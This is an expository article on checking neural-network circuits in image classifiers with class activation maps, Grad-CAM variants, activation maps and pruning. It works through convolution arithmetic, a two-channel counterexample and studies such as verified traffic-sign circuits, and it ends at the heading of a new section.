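# Class activation maps and maximally activating images as checks on neural network circuits

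## Features, circuits and what a picture of a circuit is asked to show

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that computes one identifiable thing, such as the presence of a car wheel or of a curve at a certain angle. The term belongs to mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks and explain the steps from input to output. An image classifier contains millions of learned numbers, too many to read one by one, but a circuit should be small enough to read. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical circuit for "crocodile" that consists of filters for scales, sharp teeth and long snouts, plus the connections between them. An engineer could use such a circuit to work out why the model fails on some photographs, check it for bias, or edit one behaviour without changing the rest.

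Those uses all assume that the circuit does what its discoverers believe it does. In vision networks, researchers often check this by laying a heatmap over a photograph to see which regions drive the response. A standard kind is the class activation map, a sum of the network's internal response maps, each weighted by its importance to an output. Researchers also look at maximal images, which make a circuit respond very strongly, and at minimal images, which give it its lowest value. They can find both in a dataset or generate them with an optimisation procedure that adjusts pixels step by step. How much any of these pictures establishes depends on what someone has claimed about the circuit, and understanding those claims requires some idea of how a network produces a response.

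### From pixels to activation maps

The classic work on visual circuits concerns convolutional networks. According to the chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, they remain a cornerstone of computer vision alongside vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another.

The basic operation, convolution, slides a kernel across the whole image one step at a time. The kernel is a small grid of weights, often three by three or five by five. At each position, each weight is multiplied by the pixel value underneath, and the sum of the products goes into a new grid. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, the input is a three-by-three grid holding the numbers 0 to 8, and the kernel is two by two, with weights 0, 1, 2 and 3. At the top left the sum is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. The other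 positions give 25, 37 and 43.

A kernel's weights determine which patterns it detects. Another example in the chapter uses an image of a vertical black band (pixels of value 0) on a white ground (value 1), and a kernel with two weights, 1 and −1, side by side. The sum is 1 where white changes to black, −1 where black changes to white, and 0 everywhere else. If the image is turned on its side, every sum is 0, because this kernel responds only to vertical edges. The weights can also be learned rather than chosen by hand. Ten rounds of training from a random start brought them close to 1 and −1.

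The layer then adds a constant, called the bias, to produce the pre-activation. The ReLU function keeps positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. In the example, ReLU changes the value for the black-to-white edge from −1 to 0, so the output no longer distinguishes that edge from a blank wall.

Colour photographs arrive as three grids, for red, green and blue, and layers deeper in a network may take in hundreds. A convolutional layer has a separate kernel for every input grid and adds up the results. In Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, one kernel contributes 37 at a given position and the other 19, so the output there is 56. The full set of kernels with its bias is a filter. A filter together with its outputs is a channel, or unit, and the grid of values that a channel produces for one image is its activation map. In symbols, before ReLU:

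A_out = Σ_in (w_out,in ∗ A_in) + b_out

Here A_in is the map of one input channel, w_out,in is the kernel that connects this channel to the output channel in the next layer, b_out is the bias, and ∗ is the sliding sum. Circuit diagrams draw each kernel as a line between two dots, one for each channel.

Each value in an activation map depends on a limited patch of the image, its receptive field, and the patch grows with depth. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width of the patch for a network with a single path from input to output:

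r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

In this formula, k_l is the kernel width in layer l, and s_l is the stride, the number of positions the kernel moves at each step. Three layers of three-by-three kernels with a stride of one cover a patch seven pixels wide. If the first layer has a stride of two instead, the patch is eleven pixels wide. These widths are outer limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the pixels with real influence fill only a fraction of the theoretical patch, and that their influence follows a Gaussian distribution. A box around a unit's whole receptive field therefore tends to overstate how much of the photograph influenced the unit.

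### Features, and the circuits that compute them

Much of the vocabulary for what these maps represent comes from *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, an essay by a team then at OpenAI. In its glossary a feature is any function that assigns a single number to an input. In practice that means a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, write it as

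f(x) = F(x) · d

where F(x) is the list of activations in the layer for image x, and d is a list of coefficients that fix how much each unit counts. If d is 1 for one channel and 0 for all the others, the feature is simply that channel. Most experiments stick to this case because it is convenient. It may not be the natural one: training makes the channels of a layer useful jointly, as Dive into Deep Learning cautions, so the network's edge detector may be a mixture of channels and no single one of them.

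A feature, as defined so far, doesn't have to mean anything. A semantic feature is one whose activation tracks something a person can name, such as a wheel or a floppy ear. Olah and colleagues set a stricter standard for what they call a meaningful feature, which must genuinely respond to the property itself. They also note that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that happens to correlate with the object. The difference is easy to miss because a detector of dog fur and a detector of dogs will give the same result on most ordinary photographs.

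Some units respond to several unrelated things, and the literature calls them polysemantic. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that the OpenAI team studied, unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Connections between such units are hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can consider them separately.

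A circuit is a subset of the network's units and connections that computes a given feature or output. Researchers differ on the details. Olah and colleagues describe a subgraph, with features as its nodes and weights as its edges, while Anani and colleagues want the subnetwork to be minimal as well. For Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, who work on vision transformers, a circuit is a set of connections, and it is faithful if the model still performs its task when computation runs through the circuit only. Formally, performance may drop by at most a small amount ε:

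M(whole network) − M(circuit) ≤ ε

where M is a measure such as classification accuracy. A circuit for one internal feature has no task score of its own to preserve. Its faithfulness is the closeness of its activations to those of the target feature, meaning the feature as the intact network computes it.

Running a circuit on its own also requires deciding what to do with the rest of the network. Hamblin and colleagues set the excluded weights to zero. Żukowska and colleagues leave the rest of the network running, but feed it activations from a copy of the photograph with the object painted out. The same circuit could score differently under the two procedures, so a faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows how the rest of the network was handled.

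### The car circuit

The best-known early claim that people can read a circuit from pictures of its parts concerns a unit that detects cars, which Olah and colleagues identified in a mid-to-late layer of InceptionV1. It receives input from units in the preceding layer that detect windows, wheels and car bodies. Wheels excite the car unit when they appear at the bottom of its receptive field, and windows excite it when they appear at the top, so the weights together look like a crude description of a car.

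To read a circuit in this way, a researcher first makes pictures for each unit, usually an optimised maximal image and a handful of photographs that activate the unit strongly, and uses them to suggest a name for it. Once the units at both ends of a kernel have names, the researcher can put its weights into words. For example, a positive weight in the lower half of the wheel kernel means "a wheel down here counts in favour of a car". In a talk the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) described optimised images as the team's "variable names" for neurons, more memorable and informative than a code such as 4b:409. He also said explicitly that the weights make sense only to someone who has already understood the neurons.

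The labels for both the inputs and the output of the car circuit therefore come from the pictures. If the "wheel" unit in fact responded to any dark ring, the kernel would look the same, with its positive weights at the bottom, but the claim about wheels would be wrong.

*Zoom In* claims that "You can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights", but it calls its general claims speculative. It reports that the layer after the car detector has no pure car unit. The network spreads the car feature over a number of units that seem mainly to detect dogs, an arrangement the paper calls superposition. For the feature it studies most closely, a family of curve detectors, the paper gives seven arguments rather than relying on pictures alone. Two use optimised images and strongly activating photographs. The other five involve testing the detectors on synthetic curves, rotating photographs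 until one detector stops responding and its neighbour takes over, reading the incoming weights, checking which later units use the detectors, and writing a set of weights by hand that imitates them. The paper still allows that some rare other stimulus might activate the detectors.

The essay does not run these tests on the car circuit. Hamblin and colleagues, who admired this work and wanted to automate it, point out that zooming in on three kernels ignores every other connection into the car unit. They ask what justifies choosing those three, and how much of the unit's behaviour would survive if it had no other inputs. A diagram that stops one layer back also leaves out where the wheel unit gets its input, so it explains car detection in terms of units that still need explaining.

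### Cutting a circuit out of a network

Their answer borrows from pruning, a technique that engineers use to shrink networks by deleting the parts that matter least. Ordinary pruning tries to preserve the accuracy of the whole network. Hamblin and colleagues try to preserve one feature and let everything else go. Stated exactly, the task is to find the subnetwork of at most κ parameters for which the total change in the feature, summed over a set of images, is smallest:

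minimise Σ_x | f(x; full network) − f(x; subnetwork) |

Every parameter in the subnetwork must either keep its original value or be zero. This rules out retraining, which is normally a routine part of pruning, because a subnetwork trained further might learn to reproduce the feature in a new way. It would then be poor evidence of how the original network computes the feature.

There are too many subsets of kernels to try them all. One AlexNet channel in the study has 12,864 upstream kernels, and there are more than 10⁴³ ways to choose 13 of them. So the method scores each kernel and keeps those with the best scores.

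1. Choose the target feature f, here a single channel. Since a channel produces a whole map for each image, use the sum of the absolute values in the map as the quantity to preserve.
2. Run an image through the network and compute the gradient of that quantity with respect to every weight upstream, which is the rate at which f changes as the weight changes.
3. Multiply each weight by its gradient, take the absolute value, and average over the n weights of the kernel:

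   S(kernel) = (1/n) Σ_i | w_i · ∂f/∂w_i |

4. Add up each kernel's scores over all the images.
5. Rank the kernels, keep the top fraction, set the rest to zero, and do not retrain.

The product of a weight and its gradient is a first-order estimate of how much f would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 scores 1, while a weight of 3 with a gradient of 0.01 scores only 0.03. The size of a weight alone can mislead, because a strong connection may reach the target feature only through a very weak one, which makes the gradient small.

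In the pruning literature, this weight-times-gradient score is called SNIP. Hamblin and colleagues compared it with two related scores, ActGrad and FORCE. ActGrad multiplies gradients by the activations a kernel produces instead of by its weights. FORCE applies SNIP repeatedly, removing some kernels in each round. This addresses a weakness of scoring only once, which estimates the effect of removing each kernel from an otherwise intact network even though thousands of others will also be removed. The baselines were weight magnitude and random selection.

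The test covered AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, which are convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It also included a second AlexNet with extra training that pushed many of its weights toward zero. In each model the researchers drew 60 channels at random, from the third convolutional layer to the last, and scored the kernels on 2,000 ImageNet images, two per class. They then extracted circuits at 13 levels of sparsity, keeping from 99% of the kernels upstream of the channel down to 0.1%. They measured success by the absolute value of the Pearson correlation between the channel's original activations on the 2,000 images and the activations that the circuit produced by itself.

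All three gradient-based scores did about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in places, and all three did better than weight size. The team used ActGrad from then on, so their more striking results come from that score and not from weight times gradient. They extracted circuits for all 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. In the version with the extra training, all 896 kept a correlation above 0.99 with half of their kernels removed. With fewer than about a fifth of the kernels left, some channels degraded quickly, while a few still matched well at 0.1%. At 0.1%, about 81% of the circuits no longer had an unbroken path from the image to the target feature, and the researchers scored those as zero.

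In one of the method's best results, a circuit of just 13 of the 12,864 kernels upstream of channel conv3:56 produced activations highly correlated with the original channel's. The circuit is small enough to draw in full on a page. From the thickest lines in the diagram, Hamblin and colleagues concluded that the channel mostly checks for a magenta dot at the middle right of its receptive field. They add that someone who had only the optimised image for the original channel might have guessed a far more complex function.

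These are good results, and they show how much of a feature survives in a circuit far better than a diagram of three hand-picked kernels can. The measure is lenient, though, because correlation ignores scale and offset. A circuit whose activations were all half the size of the original's would score a perfect 1, and so would one with every sign reversed, because the researchers took the absolute value. They argue, reasonably, that the original activations are easy to recover from the circuit's in such cases. But the rest of the network doesn't make this conversion, so a later unit that received the halved or inverted signal could behave quite differently. The researchers also used the same images to choose the kernels and to score them, so the figures don't show how well a circuit works on new photographs. This is a real concern for circuits in general, which can change when researchers swap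 in different examples of the same thing, as Anani and colleagues point out.

### Reproducing a feature and naming it

Calling a set of kernels "the wheel circuit" implies both that those kernels, without the others, reproduce the activations of a certain channel and that the channel's activations track wheels. Evidence for either claim can look like evidence for both.

A circuit can reproduce a channel's responses accurately even if the channel's label is wrong. Suppose a channel labelled a wheel detector responds to any dark ring, and pruning yields a circuit with a correlation of 0.99. The circuit reproduces the channel well, but it also responds to any dark ring, so the label is still wrong. Conversely, a channel might really track wheels while the three kernels in a diagram account for a small part of its response. The label is then right, but the circuit is a poor account of the channel.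 A high correlation doesn't support a label, because the label isn't used to calculate it. The 13 kernels for conv3:56 would have the same correlation whether the channel was called a magenta-dot detector or had no name.

*Zoom In* aimed to explain how a network computes something, but a subnetwork can reproduce the right values without showing how the original network computes them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) makes this point about circuits for a model's final output, whose faithfulness reflects only performance and does not ensure that they mirror the internal computation. The ban on retraining helps, since every kernel in one of Hamblin's circuits comes from the original network, but a different set of kernels might have done as well.

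Researchers rely on pictures for the label. Olah used the unit 4b:409 in InceptionV1 to show why the choice of picture matters. The photographs that activate it most are of dogs' heads, but a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector for a fur texture found only on heads, would pick out the same photographs. The optimised image showed snout, eyes and fur in one overall arrangement, which Olah took as support for something more like a dog-head detector. The argument is sensible, but it rests on a judgement by eye about a single channel in the intact network. A circuit cut out of that network is a different object and may have different pictures. Hamblin and colleagues took care to use images from the pruned circuit in their diagrams, whereas earlier diagrams had used images from the full model.

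The three kinds of picture test different parts of a label. A heatmap shows where in an image the circuit responds. If a supposed wheel circuit responds over the wheels of a parked car and not over the road, this is modest evidence for the label, but the map does not show whether the circuit responded to the roundness, the rubber or the shine of the hubcap. A maximal image shows what excites the circuit, so it can separate some of those possibilities. However, it is only one of many stimuli that could excite the circuit. For a polysemantic unit such as 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars, it could show a convincing cat and no sign of a car.

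A minimal image shows what gives the lowest value, and the pre-activation is the right value to use. For example, the two-weight edge kernel has its lowest pre-activation, −1, at an edge from black to white, which shows that the kernel is sensitive to the direction of the change as well as its presence. After ReLU, that edge scores 0, the same as a blank wall, so no single pattern gives the lowest value.

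## Class activation maps of a circuit

Class activation maps began as a way to locate objects in photographs with a classifier trained only on whole-image labels. Researchers have since used them to compare a circuit with the network it came from, by computing a heatmap for each and checking whether both highlight the same part of the photograph. The usefulness of this comparison depends on what the map's values are computed from.

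### From a class score to a heatmap

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that have a very simple ending. The last convolutional layer produces one activation map per channel, a pooling step boils each map down to a single number, and the classifier multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the products. Write A_k(i,j) for the value of channel k at row i and column j, and w_k for the weight that connects channel k to the class in question. If the pooling step adds up the values in each map, the score for the class is

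S = Σ_k w_k · Σ_ij A_k(i,j)

Swapping the two sums leaves the result unchanged:

S = Σ_ij M(i,j), where M(i,j) = Σ_k w_k · A_k(i,j)

M is the class activation map. Its entries add up to the class score, so each entry is exactly the amount that one position contributed. The class score is the raw output, before softmax turns the scores for all classes into probabilities. Many networks average each feature map instead of summing it, which divides every entry of M by the number of positions, Z, but leaves the pattern the same.

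The map is coarse, with 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 values in the networks that Zhou and colleagues modified, and software enlarges it to the size of the photograph. It still locates objects well. The team drew a box around the largest region above 20% of the map's maximum, and their best network, which was trained without any boxes, had a localisation error of 43% on ImageNet's validation images with five guesses per image. The map also varies with the class. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

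Class activation maps require a network with this simple ending. Networks such as AlexNet and VGG instead have several dense layers after the last convolution, in which every output takes input from every position. Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain. Accuracy usually fell by only one or two percentage points, but retraining rules the method out for most work on circuits, which has to keep the original weights.

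### Gradients in place of classifier weights

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for retraining by estimating each channel's weight from gradients. For a class score y, they compute how fast y changes with each value in the channel's activation map, and take the average over the map:

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i,j)

The heatmap is then the weighted sum of the activation maps, with negative totals set to zero:

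L(i,j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A_k(i,j) )

In a network with the simple ending and sum pooling, raising any value in map k by one raises the score by w_k. The gradient is therefore w_k at every position, and so is its average, α_k. Grad-CAM thus gives the same map as the original method, apart from the ReLU. With average pooling, every α_k is w_k/Z, which divides the whole map by Z. This difference disappears when software rescales the map for display.

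With more layers after the last convolution, the gradient can differ between positions and between photographs. The average is then an approximation, and the entries of the map no longer add up to the score.

Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to keep only the regions that count in favour of the class. They reasoned that negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture. Their test supports using the ReLU to locate objects, since the error in placing a box rose from 59.65% to 74.98% without it. The same reasoning doesn't carry over to a circuit, because some of its connections may be there to lower the output.

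### A deleted channel that leaves the map unchanged

A network with two channels is enough to show the problem. Suppose the network uses sum pooling and each channel has a two-by-two activation map, written with a semicolon between the rows.

| | Activation map | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | [4, 0; 0, 0] | 0.5 | 2 |
| Channel 2 | [0, 0; 0, 4] | −0.25 | −1 |

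The score is 2 − 1 = 1. The weighted sum of the maps is [2, 0; 0, −1], and after the ReLU the Grad-CAM map is [2, 0; 0, 0].

Deleting channel 2 doubles the score to 2. The weighted sum becomes [2, 0; 0, 0], which has no negative values for the ReLU to remove, so the Grad-CAM map is still [2, 0; 0, 0]. The heatmaps of the full network and the circuit are therefore identical, even though the circuit's output is twice as large. The original class activation map, which has no ReLU, would show the change, because its bottom right value goes from −1 to 0.

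Other ways of choosing the weights don't necessarily help. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) computes them from positive derivatives only, so channel 2 would get a weight of zero. Ablation-CAM sets each channel to zero in turn and uses the relative drop in the score as the weight, which for channel 2 is (1 − 2)/1 = −1. That is a fair measure of what the channel does, but the method also ends in a ReLU, which removes the negative entry. Separate maps for positive and negative evidence would keep it.

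Rescaling hides a second kind of change, in the map's overall magnitude. If both weights in the example were half as large, the score would be 0.5 and the map [1, 0; 0, 0]. With each map stretched to fill the same colour range, the two pictures would be identical. The correlation that Hamblin and colleagues used also ignores this change. Printing the score beside each heatmap and using the same numerical colour scale for all of them would reveal both problems with very little extra work.

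### Computing the map inside a pruned circuit

When the map belongs to a circuit and not to the whole network, the formula looks nearly the same:

L_circuit(i,j) = ReLU( Σ_(k in circuit) α′_k · A′_k(i,j) )

The circuit's class activation map sums over fewer channels than the full network's. The activation maps A′_k can differ from the originals because some of the kernels that fed them are gone. The weights α′_k can differ too, since they depend on the layers between the channel and the output, and pruning may have cut some of those paths. Both have to be computed by running the circuit by itself. Taking A_k and α_k from the full network and leaving out the channels outside the circuit shows what the circuit's channels contribute while the rest of the network is still running, which can be useful but isn't a class activation map of the circuit.

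The simplest case is pruning a single layer, which *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) does in networks that predict judgements of how authentic an image is. The procedure removes channels from the last convolutional layer step by step, keeps the set with the lowest prediction error, and computes Grad-CAM from that set. The earlier layers are frozen, so the remaining activation maps do not change. The paper chooses the channels using the same images that the heatmaps explain, and it warns that accuracy after this pruning does not measure how well the model generalises.

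Removing more weights can damage the map in ways that are hard to interpret. In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) pruned classifiers of birds and skin lesions in 15 rounds, removing 10% of the weights each time, and compared Grad-CAM maps by eye. According to *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025), the highlighted pixels moved from the object to the background as the networks became sparser. It is unclear how far this counts against small circuits, because the networks were trained further after each round, which circuit researchers avoid. The retraining may have contributed as much to the shift as the missing weights did.

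Collapsed gradients may also cause poor heatmaps. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026), a study of medical images, reports that deleting the smallest weights, a standard pruning method, left the size of the activations largely intact but badly degraded the Grad-CAM maps. The gradients of the class score with respect to those activations had collapsed, which the paper offers as a plausible explanation because Grad-CAM multiplies activations by averaged gradients. A poor heatmap from a heavily pruned circuit therefore does not prove that the circuit has lost the feature. Plotting the unweighted activation maps alongside the heatmap would help to show whether the response is still there.

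### Heat where the network cannot use the image

Grad-CAM can also fail in the opposite direction, by highlighting a region that has no effect on the output. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that cannot use part of the image. They took a design based on VGG16, whose last activation maps have 14 rows, fixed at zero every weight that connects the bottom nine rows to the next layer, and trained the network on ImageNet. As a result, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, about 24% of the image, cannot influence the prediction. The network still reached 66.5% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for a version that kept those weights.

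The team made two sets of 100 test images, one by splicing photographs together and the other with generated images. Each image had one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the dead strip. The team scored each method by dividing the root of the summed squares of the heatmap inside the strip by the same quantity for the whole heatmap. A correct method would score zero. Grad-CAM scored about 22% on both sets, and six of the other seven methods also put heat in the strip.

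This happens because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight. If a channel responds to dogs' heads, and heads in the upper part of the picture raise the score, the channel gets a positive weight. Grad-CAM applies that weight to the channel's entire map, so it also highlights a head in the dead strip.

The same error could occur in circuits. Pruning also sets weights to zero, and a circuit that keeps only some of the weights in a dense layer could easily have dead regions of this kind. Removing whole convolutional kernels, as Hamblin and colleagues do, wouldn't create such a strip, because a kernel applies the same weights everywhere. But a milder version of the error could still affect any circuit whose later layers treat positions differently, such as the car detector in InceptionV1, which wheels excite mainly at the bottom of its receptive field.

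The one method that scored zero was HiResCAM, which skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position:

L(i,j) = ReLU( Σ_k ∂y/∂A_k(i,j) · A_k(i,j) )

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proved that HiResCAM's maps reflect the locations used by any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee. However, in the network with the dead strip, HiResCAM's maps were blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only 24% was unusable. Receptive fields overlap, so pixels under a blank cell can still affect the output through a neighbouring cell. HiResCAM is the safer choice for checking a circuit when both methods are available, as long as nobody takes a blank area as proof that the pixels there had no effect.

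### When the target is an inner feature

Grad-CAM can be applied to a circuit for an inner feature, which has no class score, because y can be "any differentiable activation", according to Selvaraju and colleagues. A researcher can replace y with the target feature f, for instance the sum of one channel's activation map, and compute the heatmap at an earlier layer. The heatmap shows which earlier responses increased the feature, and at which places.

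Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients causes more trouble here than it does with class scores. For example, the edge kernel in *Dive into Deep Learning* has weights of 1 and −1 and is applied to an image of a black band (0) on white (1). If the image is treated as the earlier map and f is the sum of the kernel's outputs after ReLU, then at each change from white to black the gradient of f is 1 at the white pixel and −1 at the black pixel next to it. The gradients average to exactly zero over the image, so Grad-CAM gives a blank map even though the unit is responding strongly. HiResCAM instead multiplies each gradient by the pixel value at the same position. This gives 1 × 1 = 1 at the white pixel and −1 × 0 = 0 at the black one, so it marks the white side of the edge.

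The same cancellation can affect any feature that depends on contrast between neighbouring positions. If f is the channel's value at a single position, gradients are zero outside that position's receptive field, but Grad-CAM applies the averaged weight to the whole map, so heat can appear in places the unit has no connection to.

A simpler option is to plot the target channel's own activation map, which needs no gradients or weights and shows directly where the feature responds. These maps can also be used to compare a circuit with the network. For example, Hamblin and colleagues extracted a 13-kernel circuit for conv3:56. Comparing the circuit's map of that channel with the original network's would show where on a photograph the two differ, which can't be seen from a single correlation over 2,000 images.

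### The traffic-sign comparison

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) makes the most direct use of Grad-CAM to compare circuits. Hadad and colleagues wanted circuits with a mathematical guarantee. Most search methods check a circuit against the full network on a handful of images, and the agreement may break if the pixels change slightly. Hadad and colleagues instead used a verifier, a program that can prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a given range.

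Their traffic-sign network is small. It has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by two dense layers that choose among 43 kinds of German road sign. The search starts from the full network and goes through the filters one by one, from the later layer to the earlier. It sets a filter's output to zero and removes the filter for good if the circuit still passes a test. They ran it with two different tests:

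- In the sampling version, the circuit's score for the correct sign must be within 5.0 of the full network's score on each of three photographs of that sign.
- In the provable version, the verifier must certify the same limit for every image obtainable from those photographs by changing each pixel value by at most 0.001.

Across the 129 sets of photographs, the sampling version kept 28.9 filters on average and the provable version kept 29.6. Only 27.6% of the sampled circuits satisfied the limit over the whole range, compared with 100% of the provable ones. The provable version took about 16 minutes per circuit, while the sampling version took a fraction of a second.

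For the heatmaps in an appendix, Hadad and colleagues picked pairs of circuits of comparable size in which the sampled circuit had failed the robustness check and the provable one had passed. The figure shows one such pair for a roundabout sign, with 26 filters in the provable circuit and 35 in the sampled one. The team computed Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer for the full network and both circuits, with the correct sign as the target. They used the clean photograph and an adversarial version that they had deliberately altered within the 0.001 limit, which looks the same to a person.

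On this sign, the map of the 26-filter circuit matched the full network's map well. The map of the 35-filter circuit matched it less closely and lost some of the emphasis on the inside of the sign. The heat in the 35-filter circuit's map moved between the clean and the altered photograph, while the 26-filter circuit's map hardly changed. Hadad and colleagues suggest that the provable circuit may keep its focus better under perturbation. They call the exercise informal and say it is not central to their evaluation.

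That caution is justified for other reasons too. The figure shows one sign, from pairs selected because one circuit was robust and the other wasn't, so it doesn't show how often the maps would differ in this way. The comparison is by eye, with no measure of how similar two maps are. The sizes are also unusual, because the provable circuits were slightly larger on average, so a reader who remembers only "26 beats 35" will get the wrong impression of the method. The certificate also limits only the score for the correct sign, not where the heat falls.

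A steady heatmap isn't good evidence of a steady output either. Selvaraju and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, dropped from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still covered the dog. They considered this a strength of Grad-CAM, which makes sense if the aim is to find the dog, but the map fails as a check on whether a network or circuit still behaves the same. In the traffic-sign case, the evidence of stability comes from the verifier, which the heatmap just illustrates.

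The certificate concerns a fixed circuit under small changes to the image, so it also doesn't cover the choice of photographs. Anani and colleagues instead certify that the search would make the same decisions about a circuit's components if someone added, removed or swapped a few of the example images. Since each traffic-sign circuit was found using only three photographs, their choice seems at least as pressing a worry as small changes to the image.

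Hadad and colleagues also looked at single filters in a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday images. In an altered picture of a bird, much of the alteration fell below the bird. Three first-layer filters that appeared in both the sampled and the provable circuit gave negative or near-zero values in that area, while a fourth, present only in the provable circuit, gave strongly positive values. The maps could show negative values because the layer has no ReLU and the team kept the signs. The team suggests that the fourth filter helps to stabilise the signal. The verifier could not certify the circuit when the search tried to drop this filter, but the explanation involving the area below the bird is based on the picture.

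### Cropping photographs with a unit's own map

Activation maps are also used in circuit diagrams to select which part of a photograph to show. An early version, in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), rescales a channel's activation map to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the image and overlays it on the photograph in colour. Because of this rescaling, a map that peaks at 0.1 and one that peaks at 10 both end up with a bright red spot, so the overlay shows where the response is strongest but not whether it is strong.

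Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, go further and cut the photograph down. Their method starts from channels that respond unusually strongly to a given image and traces connections forward through the network, producing a separate circuit for each starting channel. To illustrate a channel, they select four of the ten validation images that activate it most and process each one as follows:

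1. Enlarge the channel's activation map to the size of the image and blur it slightly.
2. Apply a threshold, which splits the image into active and inactive areas.
3. Draw a box around the largest connected active area and crop the image to it.
4. Darken whatever inside the crop falls below the threshold.

The crops are much easier to interpret than whole photographs. In ResNet50, the crops for one circuit show wheels on tanks, minibuses and moving vans, so a reader can quickly see that wheels are the common element. With the uncropped pictures, "vehicle" would have been just as good a guess.

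Crops also remove evidence that might count against an interpretation of a channel. If a channel responds to two separate areas, the crop shows only the larger one. The response inside the crop can depend on pixels outside it, because the receptive field may extend beyond the crop. For example, a channel that responds to a wheel only when there is road under it would produce the same crop as a channel that responds to any wheel.

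Kwon and colleagues link two channels only if setting the first to zero noticeably reduces the second and the two share enough of their most strongly activating images. The crops in the diagram also come from these top images, so connected channels will tend to show similar photographs whatever the network does with them. When a concept seems to develop smoothly from layer to layer, that is partly a result of the selection rule. The team's ablation tests avoid this problem because they don't depend on the crops. They remove whole circuits and measure the effect on the output.

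### EXP-CAM, a different method with a similar name

The "CAM" in EXP-CAM, a method by Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), stands for classifier activation matching, and the method doesn't produce a class activation map. For each photograph, it trains a small network from scratch to output a mask that keeps some pixels and hides the rest. The training rewards masks that are small and compact, leave the predicted class unchanged, and keep the classifier's internal activations similar to those for the full photograph. It also replaces the hidden pixels with random noise and penalises the mask if the prediction changes.

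A mask of this kind identifies pixels that are enough to keep the prediction. For a photograph of an Entlebucher, a Swiss herding dog, about 5% of the pixels sufficed for ResNet-18, and the classifier's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. Suhail and colleagues then derive a circuit from the masked image by keeping the most active channels in each layer and scoring the connections between them by weight and activation. A further test, with the other channels switched off, is needed to establish that these channels are sufficient, because the ranking only shows that they are active.

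The paper compares its masks with Grad-CAM on several photographs. For a house finch, the mask covers the bird, while Grad-CAM highlights the beak and some background. The masks look cleaner, but the settings differ between photographs. The penalty on the mask's size, for example, ranges from 5.3 for a jackfruit to 80 for a window shade. When the researchers dropped that penalty, the mask grew to cover the whole object, so the neat outline depends partly on the penalty they chose.

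### Location, agreement and the property behind them

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM heatmaps to find a gender imbalance in a classifier's training data. They had trained the classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and its accuracy on new photographs was 82%, lower than expected. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, so they checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a balanced test set rose to 90%, and the heatmaps in their examples highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves instead.

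The heatmap highlighted the face, which was enough to start a useful investigation, but it did not show that gender was the property that mattered. A classifier that relied on hair length, make-up or beards would have produced heat in the same place. The team identified gender by counting the pictures and changing the training set.

Heat on the wheels in a wheel circuit's map is likewise evidence about which part of the image the circuit uses, but only if the map depends on the circuit's weights, which researchers can test by randomising them. If the full network's map for the same target covers the same places, that is evidence that the circuit and the network use the same parts of the image, though the two-channel example shows that their outputs may still differ by a factor of two. But suppose one circuit responds to the dark ring of the tyre and another to the spokes. On an ordinary photograph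 of a car, their heatmaps would cover nearly the same patch, so comparing them would not distinguish the circuits. Researchers would need images that show one feature without the other, such as a tyre without a hub or a bare set of spokes.

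## Testing whether a heatmap depends on the circuit it is meant to show

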